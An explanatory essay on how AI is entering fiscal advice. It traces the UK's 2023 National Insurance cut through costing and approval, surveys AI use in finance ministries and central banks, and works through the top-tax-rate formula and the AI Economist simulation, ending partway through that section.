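# AI Advice on Fiscal Policy: Accountability, Expert Oversight and Technocratic Judgement

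## How fiscal advice is made and who decides

Fiscal policy is how a government taxes, spends and borrows. Fiscal advice is the analysis and recommendations given to the people who decide that policy, such as forecasts of the public finances, estimates of what a new tax would raise, and papers setting out a minister's options. For decades economists and civil servants have produced this advice using statistical models. Finance ministries and central banks have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the work. Some AI systems can estimate the effects of a policy and also suggest how a government should raise and spend money.

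How much that matters depends on which part of the work an AI system takes over. Britain documents its process in enough detail to follow a single measure from start to finish. In November 2023 the chancellor of the exchequer, the British finance minister, announced that the main employee rate of National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, would fall from 12 to 10 per cent from January 2024.

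### One tax cut, from proposal to audit

A measure like this usually enters the process as a line on the "scorecard", the running list of tax and spending proposals kept by the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. The Treasury normally shows a first draft of the list to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) seven to nine weeks before the chancellor speaks. The OBR is an independent fiscal institution, a public body that checks or produces fiscal forecasts and costings free of ministers' control.

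By then work is well under way on the baseline, which is the forecast of the public finances if policy does not change. Every new measure counts as a departure from it. The OBR asks departments to forecast each tax and kind of spending, then questions officials about the results. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the chancellor received the finished baseline for the latest Budget on 18 September, almost six weeks before the OBR published its final forecast. Until 2010 chancellors made the official forecast themselves, with help from civil servants whose views did not bind them. A chancellor can still reject the OBR's numbers, but under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the current rulebook, the government must then explain to Parliament why it disagrees.

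The next step is the costing, an estimate of how the measure will affect the public finances. Analysts start with a static estimate, which applies the old and new rules to the same people and assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. In 2023 employees paid the main rate on earnings between £12,570 and £50,270 a year. The average worker in HM Treasury's *Autumn Statement 2023* (2023) earned £35,400, of which £22,830 fell inside the band, and two per cent of that is about £457. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has a model that does this calculation for the whole workforce, using a 2019-20 survey of incomes that analysts project forward with the OBR's economic forecast.

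A tax cut gives people a reason to work more, because each extra hour pays better, and a reason to work less, because they are slightly richer. The OBR's *The labour supply effects of the Autumn 2023 National Insurance Contributions cut* (2024) illustrates this with a simplified case of a man who keeps 70p of each extra pound he earns. A two-point tax cut raises that to 72p, a gain of 2.9 per cent. Multiplying the gain by 0.15, the assumed strength of his response (or "elasticity"), adds 0.44 per cent to his hours. His total take-home pay rises by 2.5 per cent, and multiplying that by a second elasticity, −0.05, reduces his hours by 0.13 per cent. Overall, he works about 0.3 per cent longer. The OBR estimated that the whole package, which also cut contributions for the self-employed, would add the equivalent of 94,000 full-time workers by 2028-29, mostly from people who already had jobs.

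HM Treasury's *Autumn Statement 2023 Policy Costings* (2023) estimated that the cut to employee National Insurance would cost £8.7 billion in 2024-25 and £9.3 billion in 2028-29, after allowing for changes in people's behaviour.

Before a costing is published, the responsible department writes a note on its data and assumptions, and the OBR challenges it until it can accept the figure as "reasonable and central", or else announces that it cannot. For complicated measures, officials hold formal meetings called "star chambers", as the OBR's *Policy costings and our forecast* (2014) describes. The OBR certified every measure in the 2023 statement. In October 2026 it left one uncertified because the details changed after the deadline, though it had no concerns about the method.

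The Treasury also estimates who gains by ranking households by income, splitting them into ten equal groups and calculating the average effect on each. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2023) combined all the decisions since autumn 2022 that the Treasury could model, including help with energy bills, and showed the poorest households gaining most relative to their incomes. *A pre-election Statement* (2023), from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, looked only at the National Insurance cuts and found that about 80 per cent of the gains went to the top half of the population. Much of this follows from the design of the tax, under which an employee on £12,000 gained nothing, while anyone on £50,270 or more gained £754. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a research institute, compared the cuts with all changes to income tax and National Insurance since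 March 2021, mainly long freezes in the thresholds at which people start to pay, and found that the cuts returned less than £1 of every £4 taken. The freezes were already government policy, so they were part of the baseline and the costing included only the cuts.

None of these findings contradicts the others. But somebody has to choose which comparison a minister, or the public, sees first.

The numbers reach the minister in a submission, a short paper in which officials set out options and usually recommend one. Outsiders seldom see it. The OBR receives many more costing notes than the final statement has measures, and it keeps the discarded ones confidential, so the public record shows little of what a chancellor turned down. The minister can overrule the recommendation. In 2023 the government said it made its choice to reward work, a political aim that could not have come from a costing.

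Parliament then has to agree. The government introduced the *National Insurance Contributions (Reduction in Rates) Act 2023* as a bill on 23 November, and the House of Commons completed all the bill's remaining Commons stages in a single day, 30 November. It became law on 18 December. That timetable gives members of Parliament very little time to examine an elasticity closely. They get another chance in committee, where the OBR appears to explain its forecast judgements.

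Audit is the last stage. The National Audit Office checks the government's accounts for Parliament and reports on whether departments used money well, but by law it may not question the merits of a policy's objectives. Nobody routinely checks whether a costing was right. The OBR revises some estimates when new evidence emerges, as it did after a 2012 agreement to tax British money in Swiss banks raised much less than forecast. For most measures, though, no such evidence emerges. The Treasury knows how much it collected in National Insurance contributions in 2024-25, for example, but not how much it would have collected if the main employee rate had still been 12 per cent.

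Other countries divide the work differently. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer answers to parliament and also costs election promises for parties that ask. In the 2025 campaign, the office completed 92 requests and published 60 of them, according to the OECD's *The work of the Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer*. The European Union has 32 independent fiscal institutions, whose technical staff range from one person to 67, with a median of 6.5 (Grevesmühl 2026, *IFIs in the EU*). An office of six or seven analysts can question a ministry's assumptions but will struggle to rebuild its models.

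### The multiplier, and where the models run out

A costing covers the direct effect of a measure on the public finances. A large package also affects the wider economy. Economists usually estimate this effect with the fiscal multiplier, which is the change in total demand for each pound of tax cuts or extra spending. With a multiplier of 0.33, a £10 billion tax cut adds £3.3 billion to demand in its first year.

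That 0.33 is the OBR's starting figure for taxes. For government investment it starts from 1.00, so the same £10 billion invested would add the full £10 billion. The gap arises partly because households save some of a tax cut and spend some on imports. The OBR assumes that both effects fade to zero by the fifth year, as public activity crowds out private activity.

The New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the OBR's multipliers influence how much a chancellor feels able to spend, and it questions whether the OBR is using that power well. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) responds to the complaint that its multipliers are too low. After the big spending increase of October 2024, the OBR forecast growth of 2 per cent for 2025, but the economy grew by 1.4 per cent. That is not what one would expect if the multipliers had understated the boost, though the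 OBR admits that a single year cannot settle the matter. The OBR also treats its published multipliers as a starting point. In 2024 it reduced its estimate of the boost to demand by 0.2 per cent of GDP because the economy was already running close to capacity.

A forecaster with a good model still has to decide how much to trust its results. In 2013 HMRC used a detailed model of the whole economy to assess a series of corporation tax cuts, and concluded that higher investment and wages would recover 45 to 60 per cent of the static cost. The OBR declined to build effects of that size into its forecast, partly because the model did not include a central bank. Even without those effects, the OBR's growth forecasts for those years proved too optimistic.

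Other decisions concern things that no past data can settle. In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast for productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, having concluded that the rebound it had expected was not coming. That change alone could have reduced revenue in 2029-30 by about £16 billion, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). In the October 2026 forecast, the government meets its main fiscal rule in 2029-30 by £15 billion. The OBR gives this a 56 per cent chance, and notes that its three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts have typically missed by £34 billion. The forecast also includes a guess that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term.

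Technocratic judgement is the discretion that experts exercise when evidence and rules do not settle a policy question. Choosing 0.15 for the working man's response required such judgement. The figure came from a 2013 review of older studies, and the OBR acknowledged that the labour market had changed since and asked readers for better estimates. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but the choice of figure matters because doubling it more than doubles the man's extra hours.

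### Why interest rates sit elsewhere

The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, has no say over the payroll tax but has to respond to its effects. Its forecasters take the government's announced taxes and spending as given and work out what they imply for demand and prices. Its rate-setting committee then picks the interest rate it thinks will bring inflation to 2 per cent. Other things equal, a tax cut that leaves people with more money therefore tends to make interest rates slightly higher than they would have been.

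The OBR's *The economic effect of policy measures* (2023) estimates that the 2023 package would raise consumer prices by only 0.1 per cent, assuming that the Bank would bring demand back into line. But the 2024 Budget added £35 billion to borrowing in its peak year, and the OBR raised its forecast of the Bank's interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point as a result. Higher interest rates in turn make government debt more expensive, with a rise of one percentage point adding £16 billion to its cost on the October 2026 figures.

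The basic reason for letting unelected officials set interest rates is a temptation that economists have described formally since the 1970s. A government facing an election gains from low interest rates now, while the inflation they cause arrives later. Firms and workers know this, so they expect inflation and set prices and wages to match. The country ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in jobs. A promise of low inflation is easier to believe when it comes from people who do not stand for election. In Britain, ministers still set the inflation target, but the Bank of England decides how to meet it, and anyone can check the inflation figures to see whether it has.

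Taxes and spending have no single goal of that kind. A tax cut that sends most of its gains to the top half of the population can't be judged a success or failure until somebody decides what it was for and whose gains matter most, and voters disagree about both. This is the usual argument for leaving such choices to politicians whom voters can remove. The distinction is not absolute, since interest rates also create winners and losers, including savers and borrowers. But those losses are a side effect of the Bank pursuing its target, whereas deciding who pays is much of what a budget is for.

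### Two kinds of machine

A forecasting model turns data and assumptions into estimates. Some models consist of a few hundred equations describing the economy. Others simulate a population of households and recalculate their taxes under new rules. A third type, predictive AI, uses machine learning to find patterns in past revenue and estimate what will happen, without anyone writing the equations. With any of these, an analyst can change one input and run the model again to see how the estimate changes. The models can estimate the effects of a tax cut, but they cannot determine whether it is a good idea.

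A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can answer questions and draft documents. It can also write and run code, so it can operate a forecasting model and explain the results in clear prose. Officials already use such systems for some of this work. A language model can recommend policies as well as predict their effects. It can move from "this would cost £8.7 billion" to "the government should do it" within a paragraph, and a reader may not notice where the estimate ends and the recommendation begins. For the payroll tax cut, different institutions handled those steps.

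Using an AI system in this process raises three questions. The first is whether the advice is sound, which here means whether 0.15 is a defensible number and whether someone able to spot a bad one has checked it. The second is who answers for the advice. The three members of the OBR's Budget Responsibility Committee put their names to each forecast and take full responsibility for its judgements, and a parliamentary committee can summon them, but no one could summon a language model that had suggested the 0.15. The third is who is entitled to decide. Good answers to the first two questions do not settle this, because even a flawless costing signed by a named official would not have given its author the right to cut the tax.

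## What AI systems now do in finance ministries and central banks

Most of the work AI systems do in finance ministries and central banks is far removed from advising on which tax to cut. The OECD's *AI in public financial management*, a review of how governments use AI to manage public money, separates three kinds of use. Task automation handles clerical jobs, such as reading invoices or filing payments under the right heading. Predictive AI estimates what will happen, and prescriptive AI suggests what to do. For the 2023 payroll tax cut, an automated system might have filed the costing notes, a predictive one might have estimated the lost revenue, and a prescriptive one might have proposed the cut. The OECD finds that finance ministries have put automation and prediction first and have been cautious about prescription.

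These labels describe what a system produces but not how much power the output has. That depends on whether the output informs an official, recommends something to one, or takes effect without anyone approving it. The clerical systems often have the most power in this sense, though only over small matters.

| System | Kind of use | Role | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: sorting local spending by purpose | Automation | Decides the category | Time and accuracy figures |
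| France: choosing which payments to check | Automation | Decides what officials look at | Description only |
| European Central Bank: inflation risks | Prediction | Informs | Comparison with actual inflation |
| Sweden: forecasts of GDP | Prediction | Informs | General claim of better accuracy |
| Korea: dBrain+ budget system | Prediction | Informs | Description only |
| France: municipalities in difficulty | Prediction | Informs | Results of one trial |
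| Russia: advice on allocating spending | Prescription | Recommends | Officials' statements |
| United Arab Emirates: advisory cabinet member | Prescription | Recommends | Announcement |

### Clerical work

Brazil's National Treasury has to report what states and municipalities spend on health, education and other purposes, using an international set of categories. Officials used to sort the entries by hand, which took about 1,000 hours. According to the OECD, neural networks have reduced that to eight hours and put over 97 per cent of entries in the right category. The remaining errors matter little if they are small and random, but could distort the national figures if they fall on a few large items. The Treasury is now extending the method to spending on climate change, which is harder to automate because people disagree about what counts as climate spending and somebody has to settle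 the definition first.

France's tax and public accounts agency, the DGFiP, has a tool that selects which payment requests its staff should check. Finland's shared finance office, Palkeet, has identified more than 200 uses for automation, including routing receipts and checking the figures on them. Palkeet began with ordinary office software, added programs that follow fixed rules in 2016, and introduced machine learning in 2022. The OECD sees this as typical of public finance, where AI has mostly been added to older systems to do the same work faster.

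Ministries have been slower to let language models write official fiscal reports. The OECD suggests they worry about accuracy and who would be responsible for the text.

### How the European Central Bank estimates inflation risk

The most fully documented predictive system belongs to the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Every quarter, economists at the ECB and the national central banks publish a projection of the most likely path for inflation. Policymakers also need to know how wrong that projection could be, and in which direction. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine learning model that has helped the ECB assess this since the end of 2022. The model is a quantile regression forest, a method that Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2006.

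It starts from 60 economic indicators, which cover inflation expectations, cost pressures such as wages, economic activity and conditions in financial markets. For each past period, the computer has the values of these indicators and the inflation rate that followed. It uses this history to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether wages were growing by more than 3 per cent a year. For the periods when they were, the next might be whether firms expected to raise their prices. At each step the computer chooses the question that best separates periods followed by high inflation from those followed by low inflation. It stops when it has divided the past into small groups of similar periods.

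A single tree is unreliable because slightly different historical data could have produced quite different questions. The standard remedy is to grow hundreds of trees, which together make up the forest. The computer builds each tree from a random sample of the historical data, and at each question it can choose from only a random handful of the indicators.

To make a forecast, the economists feed in the latest indicators. Each tree uses them to place the present in one of its small groups of past periods. Past periods that often share a group with the present receive a large weight, and those that never do receive none.

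An ordinary forest would then average the inflation rates that followed those periods into a single number, whereas a quantile forest keeps the whole spread. In an invented example, the present resembles five past periods, which were followed by inflation of 1.8, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 per cent and have weights of 10, 20, 35, 25 and 10 per cent. If we add up the weights, starting from the lowest inflation rate, the total passes 16 per cent at 2.1 and 84 per cent at 2.6, so the model's range runs from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent. The ECB uses these two cut-offs, the 16th and 84th percentiles, so if the model is well calibrated, inflation should fall inside the range about two times in three.

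A forest's advantage over a simple equation is that the effect of one indicator can depend on the others. An equation with fixed coefficients might add the same amount to inflation for every extra point of wage growth, while a forest can give wages more weight when firms already expect to raise prices. But because its forecasts are built from past outcomes, a forest in its standard form cannot produce an inflation rate higher than any in its historical data.

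ECB staff then compare the range with their own projection. If the projection is near or below the bottom of the range, they read this as a sign that inflation may turn out higher than they expect. A projection near the top suggests it may turn out lower, and one near the middle suggests no particular risk.

In 2025 they made this comparison for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. For the second and fourth quarters, the model's range was mostly or entirely above the official projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than the projection. When the projection was closer to the middle of the range, it was also closer to the outcome. The range narrowed during each quarter as new data arrived, but still generally contained the final figure.

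That is a good record, but it covers only four quarters, and the economists who reported it work for the ECB. The model also had a timing advantage, because the official projection appears once a quarter while staff rerun the model several times. For the first quarter of 2025, they ran it in October, November and January, so the last run could use data released after the official projection.

In a footnote, Arce and colleagues say that a model this flexible may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where that judgement makes up for the limitations of older models. The OBR's 2024 adjustment for an economy close to capacity was one such judgement. A forest with the right indicators might account for spare capacity, which a fixed multiplier does not. But people would still have to choose the indicators and decide how much of the past is relevant. The ECB still surveys its staff about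 the risks to inflation, and its Governing Council continues to set interest rates.

### Forecasts of growth and financial trouble

Forecasts have to be explainable as well as accurate, and nobody can read through hundreds of decision trees and say briefly why a forecast changed. The OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025) describes the best-performing AI forecasting models as more accurate but less transparent. It reports that governments have therefore concentrated on using AI to test and improve their existing models rather than replace them.

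Sweden's National Financial Management Authority has tried to reduce the problem with an application that forecasts GDP and shows how much each variable contributed to the forecast. If a forecast falls, a user can see whether, say, weak exports or low consumer confidence lowered it. The OECD reports that the model outperforms Sweden's official forecasts from before the pandemic, but does not say by how much. Those years were comparatively calm, so the result is a weak guide to how accurate the model would be in a crisis. The contributions also show how the model calculated its forecast, not necessarily what drives the economy, because a variable can help to predict growth without causing it.

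Korea has focused on connecting data. Its dBrain+ system, which began operating in 2022, handles the national finances from budgeting to debt management. It draws on 63 other systems in 46 institutions, including the tax service and the central bank. One of its modules, Korea Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, uses AI to look for signs of fiscal and financial risk in real time and gives officials numerical indicators for spending decisions. The OECD gives no record of correct warnings and false alarms, and the number of connected systems is not evidence that the warnings are accurate.

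France has published more about its municipal warning system. The DGFiP already had an algorithm that scored municipalities on their past tax and financial data. The newer version learned from four years of data to predict what would happen in the fifth, which gives officials more time to step in. It also groups municipalities with similar finances without anyone defining the groups in advance.

In 2022 the agency tried the system on 2,500 municipalities. It identified about 40 per cent, or roughly 1,000, as in financial difficulty. The older algorithm had missed about 17 per cent of those, or around 170. The new system also classed the difficulties of about 35 per cent of municipalities as temporary. The 170 extra cases are an improvement only if those municipalities really were heading for trouble, and the OECD does not report how many were. A false alarm does relatively little harm, because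 officials usually respond by offering advice and helping the municipality correct its finances.

Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs has a model that comes closer to the costings ministers use. It simulates how much each beneficiary will cost over a lifetime and how many years they will spend on benefits. Officials use the results to cost new policies and prepare budget estimates. As with HMRC's tax model, the output is a number, and ministers make the decision.

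Central banks have also begun to use language models in forecasting, mainly to turn text into data. Araujo, Bruno and colleagues report in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* that the Philippine central bank improved its inflation forecasts with indicators built from domestic news. They also warn that older statistical methods sometimes suit a problem better, especially given the costs and risks of the new ones. A 2026 survey, reported in Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, found that economists still preferred traditional models for forecasting, but that most economics departments now used AI alongside them.

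### Systems that recommend

Governments have documented far less about prescriptive AI. Researchers have built experimental AI planners that design taxes for simulated economies, and some academic work suggests that AI could help divide spending between competing goals. The OECD reviewed that work in 2025 and had not identified a real case. The clearest claims since then have come from Russia and the United Arab Emirates.

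In April 2026 the Russian finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said that AI was advising officials on how to draw up the budget and divide spending among its categories. According to the Russian news site Lenta.ru, he added that AI could already suggest how to spend the available money and how to consolidate the budget, which usually means reducing the deficit. He said that a human always made the final decision.

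This could mean several things. Distributing spending among headings may be little more than clerical work. In 2025 the ministry had described using AI in a similar way to Brazil, to help assign budget codes to planned measures in state programmes. Advice on how to spend the available money would be prescriptive, and would involve the choices between health, defence and pensions that make up most of budget politics.

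The ministry's later statements also cover forecasting. Vedomosti's *Минфин планирует использовать ИИ для прогноза доходов госбюджета* (2026), a newspaper report of 1 October, cites a policy document for 2027 to 2029 in which the ministry plans to start using AI models in its forecasts of federal revenue. But by early November, deputy finance minister Nikolai Begchin said the ministry already used AI to forecast revenue and to examine departments' requests for new lines of spending. He may have been describing trials, while the document refers to a permanent system.

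Begchin spoke at a ministry strategy session covered by the Russian magazine Expert. Siluanov told staff there that AI should be in full use across the ministry's main areas of work by the next budget cycle. He wanted it to provide a "second opinion" as well as act as an assistant, with tasks including forecasting and analysing state support measures. Sber, Russia's largest bank, and the technology company Yandex demonstrated tools for writing briefing notes, checking information and building forecasts. Sber also described systems in which several AI agents work together on harder budget tasks.

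The ECB already uses its forest model as a second opinion on inflation, and a few months later it can see whether the model or the official projection was more accurate. A second opinion on how to spend public money is harder to test. If a minister follows an AI system's recommendation to move money from roads to hospitals, later statistics may show what the hospitals did with the money, but they won't show that the recommendation was correct. In the remarks that Lenta.ru and Expert reported, neither Siluanov nor Begchin named a spending decision that AI advice had changed.

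The United Arab Emirates has given an AI system a more formal role. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. As an advisory member, it would make recommendations but not decisions. It would also advise the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* quotes him as saying that the system would support decisions, analyse them immediately and give technical advice. The announcement covered policy in all sectors, which presumably includes the budget, but he did not specifically mention taxes or spending.

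There is much less evidence of what the system has done since. In January 2026, the month the system was due to start, the secretary-general of the cabinet, Maryam Al Hammadi, said in Davos that AI could inform decisions but that authority must remain human. She was talking about a different project, which uses AI to help write and update laws, and the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) does not mention the advisory member. Her principle presumably applies to both. But neither statement describes any specific advice the system gave, or what ministers did with it, so the cabinet seat is best treated as an announced role of unknown practical importance.

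Russia's central bank has set stricter limits on AI than its finance ministry has. In April 2026 the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said it used AI for routine operations and data analysis. According to www1.ru's *Nabiullina sets boundaries for AI*, she said the bank did not use AI in discussing or deciding monetary policy.

This seems surprising, since a central bank's clearer goal should make advice easier to automate. One likely explanation is workload. A rate-setting board makes one closely watched decision at a time, which a small group can discuss fully, while a national budget contains thousands of lines that officials have a few months to go through.

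Other central banks are cautious too. *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), from OMFIF, a think tank that studies central banks, draws on discussions with institutions that manage large reserves of foreign currency and other assets. These institutions let AI speed up routine work but kept it away from decisions with financial, reputational or political consequences. Those that used AI most were the most worried about it, partly because the tools often misread unusual situations.

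### How common everyday use is

Surveys differ widely on how far AI use has spread, mainly because they count different things. Individual use is now common. In Britain's Civil Service People Survey for 2025, half of Treasury respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 27 per cent across the civil service. HeadTopics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that almost 344,000 officials took part.

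The hour saved is each person's own estimate, and it could come from tidying emails as easily as from analysing a tax. In a study by Britain's business and trade department, described in the same article, staff using an AI tool called Redbox completed some tasks faster, including research, but took longer to analyse data. If that pattern holds at the Treasury, the savings may be smallest in the work most like costing a policy.

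Much of this use is informal. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, published in September 2026, covers 60 economies and finds that 44 per cent of governments' internal AI use consists of individuals doing one-off tasks, such as summarising a document or looking something up. Even among upper-middle- and high-income economies, about a third of governments described their internal use this way. A ministry that uses AI like this may have little idea how much it has contributed to the papers that reach the minister.

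Central banks show a similar gap between trying AI and depending on it. In late 2024, a statistics committee hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation that serves central banks, surveyed its members and received responses from 60 jurisdictions. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) report in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* that 88 per cent of respondents used generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Only about a quarter had several AI applications in full operation, and three-quarters restricted which tools staff could use. Respondents expected larger benefits in cyber security, statistics and research than in monetary policy.

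Interest has grown since then. Central Banking's *AI surges as focus for strategic planning* reports that half of 44 central banks made AI a key strategic goal in 2026, up from 30.8 per cent a year earlier. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), a new report for the same BIS committee, attributes this interest to AI's potential to support a wide range of central banks' activities.

The highest figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), published by the SEACEN Centre, a training and research body for Asian central banks. It reports that 89 per cent of 19 institutions in the Asia-Pacific region use AI, and that 95 per cent use it for economic analysis and forecasting. The share using AI for one purpose cannot exceed the share using it at all, so the second figure may include pilots or plans. When the centre asked which departments used AI, 11 of the 19 institutions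 named macroeconomic research and modelling, and nine named monetary policy. The centre had approached 33 institutions, and those with little to report may have been less likely to reply.

At the other extreme, Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 130 central banks and financial authorities, in which only two in ten reported advanced AI adoption. These results can all be true because most institutions have people using a chatbot, many have a model or two in a research department, and few have rebuilt an important process around AI.

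### The case for adoption

Supporters of faster adoption argue that caution is also risky. The BIS urged central banks and regulators to "raise their game" as users of AI, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *BIS urges central banks to reconsider approach to AI* (2025). The Cambridge researchers found that financial firms are adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, and argued that regulators need capable AI agents of their own to keep up with the systems they oversee. A similar argument applies to a tax authority whose largest taxpayers use AI to plan their affairs.

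The case that AI improves accuracy is strongest in forecasting. Machine learning can use far more indicators than a person or a conventional model, and can find relationships that nobody specified in advance. The OECD cites a 2018 study which found that machine learning models could outperform traditional economic forecasts, and the ECB's 2025 results also support this. Small improvements are valuable in a country like Britain, where the typical error in borrowing forecasts is larger than the government's margin against its main fiscal rule. Better forecasts would make a chancellor less likely to raise taxes to close a budget gap that does not exist.

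Speed matters because official statistics arrive late. A finance ministry that learns in August that the economy shrank in the spring has lost months in which it could have responded. Economists use "nowcasting" to estimate the present state of the economy before the official figures come out. A BIS project does this for Switzerland with data on retail sales, rail transport and health insurance, which are available sooner than official statistics. Faster analysis could also improve debate. If a costing took an hour, a minister could compare ten versions of a tax cut before choosing one, and an opposition party could examine the alternatives.

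The staffing argument may be the most persuasive for smaller countries. Independent fiscal institutions in the European Union are often tiny, and many finance ministries in poorer countries have even less expertise. A language model that can write code and explain a method could let a small team build a simulation it otherwise couldn't. The World Bank finds useful applications of AI in countries at every income level. The Philippines, for example, uses predictive AI to identify taxpayers who may be under-declaring their income.

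The OECD describes the evidence on AI's results as anecdotal and says that public studies of costs are rare, partly because many projects are still pilots. It recommends that ministries record costs and error rates before and after they introduce a system, which would show whether the time Treasury officials save goes into better analysis or into correcting its mistakes.

Old systems and scarce skills also hinder adoption. Most OECD countries run central financial management systems more than ten years old, and ministries say that scattered data and limits on sharing it often stop projects before they begin. Central banks in the BIS committee's survey named a skills shortage as one of the main barriers. This weakens the staffing argument for AI, because AI creates some kinds of work while replacing others. A ministry with few analysts can quickly subscribe to a language model, but it still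 needs someone who understands both public finance and the model well enough to notice plausible but wrong answers.

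## Which parts of fiscal judgement can be automated

To notice a plausible but wrong answer, an official needs some idea of what a right one would look like. This is hard because a recommendation such as "cut the payroll tax by two points" combines facts, estimates of cause and effect, a view of the risks, a goal, and a decision about whose gains matter most. A machine can get some of these right by describing the world accurately, but it is less obvious what getting the others right would mean.

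### The parts of a recommendation

The average worker in the Treasury's 2023 example earned £35,400. A machine's figure for a fact like this is correct if it matches the earnings data, and anyone with the data can check. Brazil's Treasury has automated work of this kind.

Causal estimates are harder to check. The OBR estimated that the 2023 package would add the equivalent of 94,000 full-time workers compared with what would have happened without the tax cut. There is a true answer, but nobody can observe it directly, so researchers have to estimate it in other ways, such as comparing people whose taxes changed with similar people whose taxes did not. A good forecasting record is not enough to make such estimates reliable. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a pattern that held under the old tax may not hold under the new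 one.

A machine can estimate probabilities accurately, in the sense that about 56 per cent of the events it gives a 56 per cent chance will happen. But the probabilities do not determine what to do about a risk. The Office for Budget Responsibility gives the British government a 56 per cent chance of meeting its main fiscal rule. Whether that is safe enough depends on how bad it would be to miss the rule compared with raising taxes now.

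A machine can follow the goal it is given, or accurately report what a party promised, but it cannot check a goal against data. For example, the government said it cut National Insurance to reward work, while another government might have spent the same £9 billion on reducing child poverty.

Most policies serve some goals and people at the expense of others, so the adviser also needs a way to trade them off. Economists use welfare weights, which set how much an extra unit of income for one person counts relative to the same unit for others. Suppose a pound counts as 1 for a nurse and 0.5 for a banker. A tax that takes £1 from the banker and delivers 60p to the nurse, with the rest lost, is then an improvement. If the banker's pound counts as 0.7, the same tax does more harm than good, even though the facts are the same.

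### How high should the top tax rate be?

Economists have a standard formula for the best tax rate on the highest incomes, which shows how closely facts and values can mix:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here t is the share of each extra pound a top earner makes that goes in tax, and g is the welfare weight on that person, relative to a pound of public revenue. The number a measures how concentrated top incomes are, and equals the average income of people above the top threshold divided by the gap between that average and the threshold. If the threshold is £200,000 and the average is £600,000, a is 600 divided by 400, or 1.5. The elasticity e measures how strongly reported income responds to tax. If e is 0.25, a 1 per cent fall in the share of each extra pound that people keep reduces the income they report by 0.25 per cent.

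The formula finds the point at which a further increase stops being worthwhile. In this example, the average top earner pays the top rate on £400,000, so raising the rate by one point would bring in £4,000 if nothing else changed. But some top earners will work less, or find ways to report less income. At a rate of 72.7 per cent they keep 27.3p of each extra pound, so losing another penny cuts what they keep by about 3.7 per cent. Multiplying this by 0.25 gives a fall in reported income of about 0.9 per cent, or £5,500. The tax lost on that £5,500 is £4,000, which cancels out the gain.

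This is the basis of the best-known result in the field, the top rate of 73 per cent that Diamond and Saez calculated for the United States in *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011). The figure covers all taxes on extra earnings, including payroll and sales taxes. It is the rate that raises the most revenue. Choosing that target is partly a value judgement, because it means setting g at zero, so that an extra pound for a top earner counts for nothing.

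Setting g at 0.5 means treating half of that £4,000 as a loss to the person who pays it. The best rate then falls to 57 per cent, where a one-point increase is worth £2,000 after that deduction and the fall in reported income costs £2,000. The best rate is also 57 per cent if g is zero but top earners respond twice as strongly to tax.

| Weight on top earners (g) | Response to tax (e) | Best top rate (t) |
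|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |

The two 57 per cent rates match because halving 1 − g has the same effect on the formula as doubling e. A minister who sees only the rate cannot tell whether the adviser cares more about the rich (a higher g) or thinks they are better at avoiding tax (a higher e). If the advice was 73 per cent last year and is 57 per cent this year, the change could reflect new evidence or new values. The minister needs to know which, because they can ask for better evidence about e, while g is a value judgement they may not share.

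Uncertainty about e complicates this further. An analyst who thinks e lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.5 might use the midpoint and, with g at zero, recommend 64 per cent. A minister who mainly fears setting the rate so high that it loses money might prefer 57 per cent. Policy also partly determines e, since a government that closes loopholes makes income harder to shift and so lowers e. Critics of the 73 per cent figure have put other values into the same formula and concluded that American top rates are already too high.

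### Machines that design taxes

An AI planner searches for the tax rates that produce the best results in a simulated economy. The idea goes back to *The AI Economist* (2020), a paper from a team at the software company Salesforce and Harvard. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) published the full version under the same main title.

The main simulation is a game in which four workers, or ten in a larger version, move around a grid collecting wood and stone. They can sell these to each other or use them to build houses, earning 10 to 30 coins per house depending on their skill. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets. The computer then shares the revenue equally among the workers. Through trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, the workers learn to earn more for less effort and the planner learns to raise a score for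 social welfare.

The researchers chose how to calculate that score, and they tried two formulas. One multiplies equality by productivity, so a 10 per cent rise in either makes up for a fall of about 9 per cent in the other. The other formula adds up the workers' well-being, but gives a worker with twice another's income half the weight.

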